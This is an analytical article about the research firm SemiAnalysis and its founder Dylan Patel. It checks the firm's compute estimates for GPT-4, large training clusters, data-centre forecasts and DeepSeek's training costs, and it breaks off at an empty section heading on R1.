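# Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis on compute as the driver of frontier AI

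## What is SemiAnalysis, and what does it claim about compute?

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that tracks the chips, data centres and electricity behind artificial intelligence. Dylan Patel founded it in 2020 and remains its chief executive and chief analyst. The firm is known for detailed estimates of things that AI companies keep secret, such as how many chips a lab has or what a model cost to train. In essays and interviews, Patel also argues that access to computing power, or "compute", largely decides which labs build the best models. That claim could be wrong even if the estimates are sound, so the two need to be checked separately.

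### The firm and its customers

*Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn that draws on a profile in The Information, describes how Patel came to start SemiAnalysis. His parents ran a motel in rural Georgia. He studied data analytics, risk management and legal studies at the University of Georgia, and has no degree in semiconductors or AI. He worked at a financial firm, quit after a disappointing bonus and started SemiAnalysis on his own. By April 2026, according to the article, he employed 85 people in 11 countries and expected more than $100 million in revenue that year, up from $20 million a year earlier. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel neither confirmed nor denied the $100 million.

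SemiAnalysis became known for its newsletter, which now has more than 318,000 subscribers. Most subscribe for free, and full access costs $500 a year. The firm earns more from institutions. It sells them a forecast of AI-chip shipments by customer, a database of more than 6,500 data-centre structures, a model of the cost of serving AI to users, and consulting, including technical due diligence for investors.

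SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* lists the firm's clients as hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), major chip companies and large investors. AI Engineer's conference listing, *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, adds AI companies. The firm therefore reports on businesses that pay it, and some of them have also donated hardware. Cloud companies and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have given more than $50 million of it to InferenceX, the firm's public benchmark of chip performance, according to Long Yue's report on the Sequoia interview for Wallstreetcn. Patel has spoken openly about the firm's clients, saying in remarks Wallstreetcn quoted that "every major company in the world pays for our data and reports."

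Patel also has stakes in about 20 startups. He had raised money for the cloud company Fluidstack through a special-purpose vehicle, and a former employee alleges in court that Patel later asked him to put internal Fluidstack information into SemiAnalysis research, then fired him for refusing. In a counterclaim, Patel says he fired the employee for misconduct at work. Both sides declined to comment, and some clients called the firm to ask how it handles their own information. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) reports that a fund with the firm's name, SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, filed a notice with the US securities regulator in July 2026 and claimed exemptions that private investment funds commonly use.

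SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* restricts staff trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and the version on the firm's main website also requires advance approval for every staff trade. A supervisory analyst, who holds a US licence for approving investment research, reviews what goes to institutional investors but not the newsletter. Neither version names a client or mentions Patel's stakes in startups.

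There is some evidence that Patel will displease people who matter to him. He told Brown (2026), in The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, once briefly barred him from its events after he published material from an upcoming conference. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, stood on stage and praised InferenceX, which had ranked Nvidia's chips first; days later Patel published a pessimistic note on the company's next generation of chips. SemiAnalysis's ranking of cloud providers gave Fluidstack a gold rating, but gave another company in which Patel holds a stake only bronze. These are single cases, and Patel picked some of them himself. A subtler worry about the general thesis is that chipmakers and cloud companies earn more when buyers believe that compute decides the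 race. But investors lose money on bad numbers, which gives the firm a strong reason to get them right.

### Counting someone else's chips

Compute means the computing power available to train, study or run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips, watts or arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOPs. Developers train most models on GPUs, a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. Training usually begins with pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and this stage normally takes the most compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Labs also use a good deal of compute, called research compute, on experiments that never become products.

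SemiAnalysis estimates computing capacity from the outside, starting with buildings. It tracks individual sites through property records, permits, power use, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests, and uses image-recognition software to speed up the reading. SemiAnalysis says its analysts recheck every site dozens of times a year. A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) put Nvidia's H100 chip at 700 watts, its share of the rest of the server at about 575 watts, and storage and networking at roughly another 10%. That comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 150 megawatts for computing equipment can power roughly 100,000 of them.

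SemiAnalysis also draws on the supply chain, building up its shipment figures from factory equipment, silicon wafers entering production and orders for chip packaging, and then assigning the chips to customers. Much of this depends on personal contacts, and a SemiAnalysis job advertisement asks analysts to "build primary-source relationships with vendors, hyperscalers and technologists". Other information comes from leaks and from the firm's work for investors. In January 2023, Patel wrote in SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* that due diligence for venture capitalists had shown the firm 21 startups and 11 large corporations training models of at least GPT-3's scale.

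Readers can check little of SemiAnalysis's data beyond the buildings themselves. The firm sells its data-centre model and does not publish it, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The nearest open counterpart comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates power, chips and cost from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI explains its steps in *Methodology*, though the Federation notes that it gives little detail on how to read the images. For one Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and computing power equal to about 199,000 H100s. It lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this "speculative". Outsiders can use satellite images to challenge the power estimate, but the images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or whose model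 it is.

### How large was GPT-4?

With a chip count in hand, an analyst can size a training run from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the cluster's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips wait for data from other chips, parts fail and runs restart, so the share is always well below 100%. The practical ceiling on the A100, Nvidia's chip before the H100, was about 60% in 2022, according to *The AI Brick Wall*.

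The same total can also come from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The model uses about two to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and training uses about four more to work backwards and calculate how to adjust the parameters. The formula counts only active parameters because some models use only some of their parameters on any given token.

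The firm used both methods on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without giving its size. That July, Patel and Wong (2023) set out the model's design in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, using information from what they called "many sources". The details were behind a paywall but leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin almost at once, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

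Patel and Wong described a model of about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each. Each token uses two experts plus 55 billion shared parameters, or roughly 280 billion in total. OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training comes to 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 2.15 × 10²⁵ they reported.

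Patel and Nishball kept that total a year later and gave the hardware as about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. They put the cluster's peak speed at 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, in which such a cluster could in theory perform 4.88 × 10²⁵ FLOP; over 100 days it could perform 5.43 × 10²⁵. Divide 2.15 by each of these and utilisation comes out at 44% and 40%. The 2023 report had different numbers:

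| | Patel and Wong, July 2023 | Patel and Nishball, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | about 25,000 | about 20,000 |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days | 90 to 100 days |
| Training FLOP | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 2.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation | 32% to 36% (stated) | 40% to 44% (implied) |

The chip count fell by a fifth but the total did not change, probably because the total was calculated from the parameters and tokens, and utilisation was then derived from that total and the chosen number of chips. If so, the agreement between the two formulas is not independent confirmation. The older figures for chip count and utilisation also fit the rest of the account better. Patel and Wong blamed the low utilisation on an "absurd number of failures" and on slow links between parts of the cluster, whereas utilisation of 40% to 44% would put GPT-4 level with the best that Patel and Nishball reported for comparable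 arithmetic on the newer H100s in 2024.

None of this matters much for the total FLOP, but it does for the cost. Patel and Wong estimated that the run cost about $63 million at $1 per chip-hour, which is roughly consistent with 25,000 chips running for 100 days, or 60 million chip-hours. With 20,000 chips, the cost would be $48 million or less. Neither figure includes experiments, failed runs, data or salaries, and Patel and Wong warned that the true cost was much higher.

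It is harder to say how far to trust the inputs. A few weeks earlier, the entrepreneur George Hotz had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, a different design with nearly the same total. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming framework PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder found the rumours credible but had no statement from OpenAI. The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence if both came from the same gossip. Still, the figure has become the field's standard order-of-magnitude yardstick. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used the run as a unit and estimated that a single site could complete more than 20 of them each month by December 2025.

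### Three claims about compute

Estimates like these feed an argument about who wins in AI, and that argument often runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Better models need more compute.
2. Gains in efficiency raise the demand for compute.
3. Whoever has the most compute leads.

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball argued bluntly that better models need more compute. They wrote that AI had seemed to stand still since GPT-4 only because nobody had been able to put much more compute into a single model. But in the same paragraph they named models from Google, Nvidia and Meta that had used at least as much compute as GPT-4 and had brought no new capabilities. They attributed this to inferior architecture. So the claim holds at best when other factors are equal. The main one is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a given capability needs. It rises as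 methods and data improve, and a lab that doubles it can reach the same result with half the chips.

Testing the claim on published figures also requires checking how those figures were produced. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, and marked the estimate as low-precision. This method assumes that compute and capability go together, so the estimate can't be used as evidence that they do.

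Patel argues that reducing the compute needed for each task increases total demand, because cheaper and better models make new tasks worth attempting faster than the world can add chips. He cites his own company, whose team of 90 was spending on AI at an annual rate of less than $100,000 in November 2025, $4 million by the end of January 2026, and $11 million by the middle of the year. A newer model might finish in one exchange, with 25,000 tokens, a job that once took ten exchanges and 100,000 tokens. After each upgrade, he said in a podcast interview reported by Zhang Yaqi for Wallstreetcn, spending dips for a week and then jumps as staff discover what they can now do. This example comes from one firm of unusually keen users, and the models became more capable as they became more economical, so the extra spending may owe more to new capabilities than to the saving on each task. Rising demand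 also doesn't determine which lab comes out ahead, since it applies to all of them.

The boldest of the three claims is that whoever has the most compute leads. It underlies the firm's 2023 essay on "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" companies. It does not follow from the need for compute, because labs differ in algorithmic efficiency and in how they use their chips. Patel and Nishball wrote that OpenAI had gained compute by mid-2024 but had used most of it on smaller models that were cheaper to run. Leading can also help a lab get more compute. In the August 2026 podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel and the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), discussed how the two labs earn more from each unit of compute than their rivals and can therefore outbid them for more. If that is right, part of the link between compute and leadership exists because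 leaders can afford more chips.

SemiAnalysis has also published the opposite view. In May 2023 it published a leaked memo by a Google employee, who argued that open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt, would catch up with Google and OpenAI. The memo had been circulating on the chat service Discord, and Patel confirmed through insiders that it was genuine, according to Wallstreetcn. SemiAnalysis did not necessarily endorse the memo by publishing it, but two months later Patel and Wong called GPT-4 "replicable" and expected at least eight other companies to match it soon. They wrote that training costs were "irrelevant" to firms of that size and that the real obstacle was the cost of inference. They listed OpenAI's most durable advantages as its users, its engineers and its ability to keep racing ahead with future models, and did not include its chips.

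## What does a larger cluster take, and have the firm's forecasts held?

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, according to SemiAnalysis's two accounts. Patel and Nishball argued in a June 2024 report that a lab would need about 100,000 H100s working on a single model to get well beyond GPT-4. OpenAI, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were already racing to build clusters of that size. Most of the report's arithmetic holds up, though one prominent comparison is misleading.

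### A cluster of 100,000 chips

The servers alone would cost more than $4 billion. The equipment would draw about 150 megawatts, and Patel and Nishball put the electricity at 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, or $124 million at a standard American rate. That is an average of 181 megawatts, so it probably includes cooling and other losses in the building. A year's electricity costs only about 3% as much as the servers, so a lab could pay double without adding much to its total costs. Getting that much power in one place is harder. In mid-2024 no single data-centre building had capacity for another 150 megawatts, according to Patel and Nishball, so a "100,000-GPU cluster" usually meant a campus of several buildings. xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis because it had no better option.

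Patel and Nishball's comparison with GPT-4's cluster is misleading. They give the new cluster 31.5 times the peak speed, but they count the A100s in 16-bit arithmetic and the H100s in 8-bit. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so with 16-bit numbers for both clusters, the new one has about 16 times the peak speed. A lab benefits from the 8-bit speed only if the coarser rounding doesn't harm the model. The table shows both cases, calculated from the utilisation rates that Patel and Nishball reported for very large training runs.

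| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FLOP per second | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.98 × 10²⁰ |
| Peak speed relative to GPT-4's cluster | 16 times | 31.5 times |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% |
| Training FLOP in 100 days | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Size relative to GPT-4's training run | 16 times | 28 times |
| Days to repeat GPT-4's training run | 6.3 | 3.6 |

### Why large clusters keep stopping

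A model of GPT-4's size needs as much as 10.8 terabytes of memory during training, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Labs therefore split each layer of the model across the chips in a server, spread the layers over many servers, and run many copies of the model in parallel on different data. After each step the copies combine their updates, and none can start the next step until all have finished, so one failed chip can stall a cluster of 100,000.

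With that many parts, failures are frequent. If each chip's network link fails once in five years (2.63 million minutes) on average, the first failure among 100,000 links should come after about 26 minutes. Microsoft and OpenAI used a networking module that halves the number of links. Patel and Nishball estimate that this increases the time to first failure to 42 minutes, even though they expect each of the new links to fail slightly more often.

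Labs limit the damage by saving the model's state at intervals. If a step takes two seconds and the lab saves every 100 steps, a failure just before the next save loses 99 steps, or 229 GPU-days of work on 100,000 chips. Saving more often would reduce the loss, but the cluster has to pause for each save. The better method is to copy the state from the memory of other chips that hold the same part of the model. This takes about 1.6 seconds and loses at most one step, or about four GPU-days in total.

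Patel and Nishball write that, without this method, a 100,000-chip cluster would spend more time restarting after network faults than training. Most of that delay would have to come from the restart itself, when engineers find the fault, swap in a spare server and reload the model, because 99 lost steps take only 198 seconds and failures come 26 minutes apart. They report that most leading labs had adopted the faster method by mid-2024, but many smaller firms had not. Two labs with the same number of chips can therefore get quite different amounts of training from them.

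### Training across several sites

The next tenfold increase would no longer fit at one site, because few places can supply a gigawatt or more and new power lines, substations and permits take years. Developers can instead train a single model at several sites, which Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, described as already under way at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The copies of the model must exchange results at every step, and distance makes them wait longer. A signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return through optical fibre, before any delay from equipment. A single chip that runs 10% slow also slows the entire run by 10%. In a training run at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down, until engineers found and removed them.

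The proposed remedy is to synchronise often between buildings on a campus, less often between campuses in a region, and rarely across the country. A lab could also let each site train independently and merge the results periodically, though the copies may then drift apart and the model may stop improving. Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra at several sites, but the evidence for OpenAI was less direct. In an October 2024 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel inferred that OpenAI and Microsoft had solved the problem because Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals for fibre to connect its data centres, though the deals show only that they meant to try. He replied, "This is where you need the secrets," when asked whether linking sites would waste 20% or 50% of the compute.

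### What did the extra compute buy?

In June 2024 the firm blamed the apparent standstill since GPT-4 on a lack of compute. By December larger clusters were running, and journalists were reporting that the next big models had disappointed. Critics concluded that scaling had stopped working, partly because labs were running out of good text to train on.

Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, replied that one supposed failure, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, had trained well. They said Anthropic had kept it in-house because it was expensive to run, and had used it to write training data and grade answers for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved a great deal while costing about the same to serve. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or tell from Sonnet's scores how much it owed to Opus. The explanation also partly supports the critics,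 because if a larger model works but costs too much to sell, scaling still has a limit, even if it is an economic one.

They also argued that pre-training was only one of several ways to use compute. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1, released that autumn, to work through problems step by step. It scored 78% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with about 70% for people with PhDs and 39% for GPT-4 with search. This kind of training uses a lot of compute because the model generates many solutions and the lab throws most of them away.

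Later models support the December argument better than the June one. OpenAI released Orion, the other supposed failure, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was large and expensive, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July. Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that by March 2026 GPT-5.4 was far better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, with fewer active parameters. He credited reinforcement learning, better data and better model design. So the critics of 2024 were wrong about progress stalling. But much of the progress came without the larger models that the firm had expected in June 2024, when it called a multi-trillion-parameter model "the obvious next step". It is harder to say how much was due to compute, because reasoning training and synthetic data also use compute, in amounts that labs rarely disclose.

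### Forecasts and outcomes

The firm's forecasts of physical construction are easier to check. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs were in the works for 2025. A month later, Patel predicted that by the end of 2025 one cluster would have 300,000 to 500,000 chips, each two to three times as fast as an H100, and would match the computing power of about a million H100s. He added that "one cluster" might mean several linked sites.

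Lee estimates that the largest single data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-size training runs a month, which allows a rough check of Patel's forecast. By the figures in the table, 100,000 H100s could complete about five a month in 16-bit arithmetic or eight in 8-bit. The site was therefore equivalent to at least 420,000 H100s in 16-bit or 240,000 in 8-bit. That is a very large increase in a year, but probably less than half of what Patel predicted, unless linked sites supplied the rest.

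He did better on the first gigawatt site. In October 2024 he expected a single one-gigawatt site in 2026, and expected it to be Microsoft's. In 2025 SemiAnalysis instead called xAI's Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling and other losses. His forecast was within 6% of that estimate but named the wrong company.

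Patel and colleagues also expected Google to reach one gigawatt across three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, by the end of 2025, and about the same across four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska by 2026. The Iowa and Nebraska forecast looks plausible. They had counted more than 500 megawatts at two of the four campuses in 2023, and adding Epoch AI's figure of 237 megawatts for Omaha brings the total to about 740. The fourth campus, in Lincoln, would have to supply the remaining 260 megawatts, and the firm expected it to become the largest. Judging the Columbus forecast would require a similar count at all three campuses there.

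The boldest forecast is not yet due. According to its summary, the October 2024 podcast would explain how labs could train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of the decade. Patel himself called 10³⁰ FLOP, about 46,500 times GPT-4's compute, "very possible" in 2028 or 2029. He was counting everything that goes into a model, including synthetic data and reasoning training, and did not expect pre-training alone to reach that figure.

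In March 2026 Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have ten gigawatts by the end of 2027. Ten gigawatts of H100s, running for a year at the 8-bit rate in the table, would deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To reach 10,000 times GPT-4 with that much power, a lab would need chips about one and a half times as productive per watt as the H100. To reach 10³⁰ FLOP, it would need chips seven times as productive, or more power. In both cases it would have to stop serving customers for the year. The 10,000-fold figure therefore looks within reach by 2030, but 10³⁰ by 2029 would take much more than the firm's forecast for 2027.

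### What limits the next clusters?

Patel's view of the main obstacle has changed as the industry has grown. In 2023 he thought it was the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, and later power and data centres. By March 2026 he thought it was the chips. A data centre takes less than a year to build, while a chip factory takes two to three years. He expected developers to get round shortages of grid power with gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells and batteries. He also expected them to accept the expense, since doubling the price of power would only raise the hourly cost of an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50.

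Memory was already in short supply. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which take three to four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so Patel expected little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. He also expected AI companies to outbid phone makers for the available supply. He projected that smartphone sales would fall 27% in 2026, from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC expected a fall of about 14%, according to Android Authority. Patel was right about the shortage but seems to have overestimated its effect on phone sales by a factor of about two.

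By 2028 or 2029, Patel argued, the limit would be a single Dutch company. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. His sum starts with one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chips:

- The main processors need 55,000 silicon wafers, each of which passes through an EUV tool about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
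- Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million.
- A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year.
- Two million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounds to three and a half tools per gigawatt.

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of these tools. ASML was making about 70 a year and would reach about 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total in use to roughly 700. At three and a half tools per gigawatt, those tools could produce 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. ASML cannot easily speed up, because it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, such as Carl Zeiss for the optics. The estimate is rough, because Patel left out improvements in the tools' speed, which would raise the ceiling, and phones and computers will take some of the capacity.

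By the autumn, data centres again looked like the tighter constraint. According to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis: GPUs Are in Surplus Now, Data Centres Will Be in 2028*, SemiAnalysis considered GPUs easier to obtain than data-centre space with power, but thought this might reverse by 2028. Wallstreetcn also reported that, at a conference on 23 October, Patel said memory and substrates, the boards on which chips are mounted, were the hardest parts of the supply chain to expand. He also warned that newer cloud companies without long-term customers were struggling to borrow.

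That same week the firm made its most aggressive construction forecast so far. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicted that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed 25 gigawatts. In response, the paper showed images of 40 campuses in advanced construction, due in 2027 and totalling more than 24 gigawatts. For Gerstner to be right, either many of those would have to be delayed or almost nothing else could open. The images are good evidence against his guess, but they account for only about half of the capacity the firm forecast.

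A month later SemiAnalysis cut its longer-range forecasts sharply. It now expects the world to spend $758 billion on AI chips in 2028 and $923 billion in 2030, 28% and 40% less than before, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It also pushed back its expected dates for 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres that had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Even if all of that capacity had been due in 2027, the forecast for that year would fall only to about 44 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis made the cuts mainly because of slower revenue growth at the leading labs and tighter financing. The Chinese news service Cailianshe added that the firm now saw a possible glut of chips in the United States, but no collapse in demand for compute.

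The new figures also make it less likely that ASML will be the limit in 2030. Patel put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. The firm forecasts less than a tenth of that amount in AI chip spending for 2030. Chips are only part of the full cost, but the gap is so wide that, on these numbers, labs and their backers would run short of money well before ASML's tools reached capacity.

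## Did DeepSeek show that a frontier model can be built cheaply?

In December 2024, DeepSeek, a small Chinese lab, released V3, a model it said had cost $5.6 million to train. American labs were then raising billions of dollars for clusters of 100,000 chips. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025 and came close to o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day (Weijin, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Investors focused on the training cost, usually rounded to $6 million, according to CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million*.

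The figure holds up as the cost of one training run, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a lab that can carry one out. Much of the public argument in early 2025 confused the two costs.

### The price of one run

DeepSeek gave the details in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning took only 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to see how much it contributes.)

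DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with the computation V3 needed. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is between a sixth and a seventh of SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's cluster could have done the pre-training in the stated time at a utilisation of about 23%. The figure would be 17% if the H800s had the same 8-bit peak speed as the H100s in Patel and Nishball's report. Both figures are well below the 35% that Patel and Nishball gave for very large 8-bit runs, so DeepSeek's chip-hours look, if anything, high for the job. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting.

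Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of tokens, though anyone can download the model and check its size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a partial check. The usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for V3's 671 billion parameters, and the paper's general formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours. A rule of thumb can't prove what DeepSeek did, but the reported run doesn't look unusual.

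### The cost of the lab

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 31 January 2025) called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared using it to treating one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, and estimated that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and that operating them cost $944 million. A lab also has to pay for ideas that fail and for slow work on those that succeed, such as the several months a team spent on one of V3's main innovations.

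SemiAnalysis was right about what the figure omitted, but DeepSeek had already said so. SemiAnalysis's own count of 50,000 chips needs more care, because it itemised only about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest depended on H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" of these. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created and financed it, which used some of them for trading.

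News coverage soon dropped these qualifications. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek operated 50,000 chips. Patel and colleagues had said they were confident that hardware spending was "well higher than $500M", but CNBC's headline presented that minimum as a maximum. Deccan Herald put server spending at $1.3 billion, so SemiAnalysis may have revised its estimate.

SemiAnalysis does not publish the model behind the $1.6 billion figure, but we can roughly reconstruct it. At the $40,000 per chip implied by Patel and Nishball's price for H100 servers, the 20,000 itemised chips would cost $800 million. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) prices an H20 at $15,000 to $25,000, so 30,000 H20s would add $450 million to $750 million, for a total of $1.25 billion to $1.55 billion. The published figure therefore seems to count most of the H20s as bought, including some that may still have been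 on order. The $500 million minimum is much safer, because the itemised chips alone would cost more than that.

The firm's main point holds even with the smaller fleet. Twenty thousand chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year, worth $350 million at DeepSeek's own rate, and V3's official training run would use 1.6% of those hours.

The cost of a training run is only part of what American labs spend, too. Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Patel and Wong had earlier put GPT-4's run at $63 million. V3's run was still several times cheaper than these, but people often made the mistake of comparing its cost with an American lab's entire budget.

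### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture of experts, like GPT-4 in SemiAnalysis's account, but it divides the work more finely. In most layers, each token passes through one shared expert and eight of 256 others, so the model uses only 5.5% of its parameters at a time. With this design, some experts can attract too many tokens while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias score, which it lowered after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raised after any in which it was underloaded. The score affects which experts receive a token but not how much weight their output carries.

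Patel and colleagues also credited multi-token prediction. V3 learns to predict more than the next token, which improves its performance for a given amount of training. When DeepSeek runs the model, it can discard the component that makes the extra predictions, or use it to draft tokens ahead and produce text faster.

The third method, multi-head latent attention, mainly reduces the cost of inference. While a model writes, it keeps data about every earlier token in memory, and V3 compresses this data. Patel and colleagues put the saving at 93.3% of the memory per query, so the same chips can hold about 15 times as much text. However, Epoch AI notes that the model has to do more arithmetic in long conversations.

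DeepSeek also had to work around the slow links between its chips. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a serious handicap for a model whose experts sit on different chips. Training requires several transfers of data, and Epoch AI estimated that just one of them, sending tokens to their experts over the network between servers, would take 11 days. Together, the transfers could have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek ran them at the same time as calculations and steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips, where the links are faster.

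DeepSeek may have saved some money by relying on models that other labs had paid to develop. Patel and colleagues believed that it had trained partly on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, V3's cost is better evidence of how cheaply a lab can follow the leaders than of how cheaply it could have been the first to build a model that good.

### Do labs spend what they save?

Patel and colleagues argued that V3 was impressive but roughly what one should expect. By common estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested tenfold. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At the fourfold rate, a model matching GPT-4 should by then have needed about 11 times less compute, and V3 used 6.5 times less. V3 was also better than GPT-4, so the 6.5 figure understates the progress, but V3 does not look like a break with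 the trend.

They expected labs to spend the savings on more capable models, because those would be worth far more than the money saved. As evidence, they pointed to rising rental prices for H100s and H200s after DeepSeek's releases. The price rise is decent evidence that people wanted chips to run the new models, but little evidence of whether labs would train larger ones, and a few weeks of prices could reflect a passing rush. Better evidence of lasting demand was available by July 2025, when Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek Debrief* that use of V3 and R1 through other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release.

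DeepSeek's next models are a more direct test. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Flash and Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the number of parameters and training tokens for each. The table uses the same formula for all four models.

| | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (SemiAnalysis estimate) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
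| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 15% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 45% |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. Even before final tuning, it scored higher than V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro with three times V3's compute, rather than settling for the saving. At the same training speed and chip rental price as V3, that run would cost about $16 million, excluding the reinforcement learning that followed.

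DeepSeek did spend more, as SemiAnalysis predicted. But V4-Pro came close to the best American models of early 2026 with less than half the pre-training compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 years earlier. This is evidence against judging a lab by the size of its largest training run.

AsiaAI.FYI reports that DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 Huawei chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The estimated cost is $2.56 billion, about 460 times the training cost that alarmed Nvidia's investors.

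### Did DeepSeek hide R1's compute?

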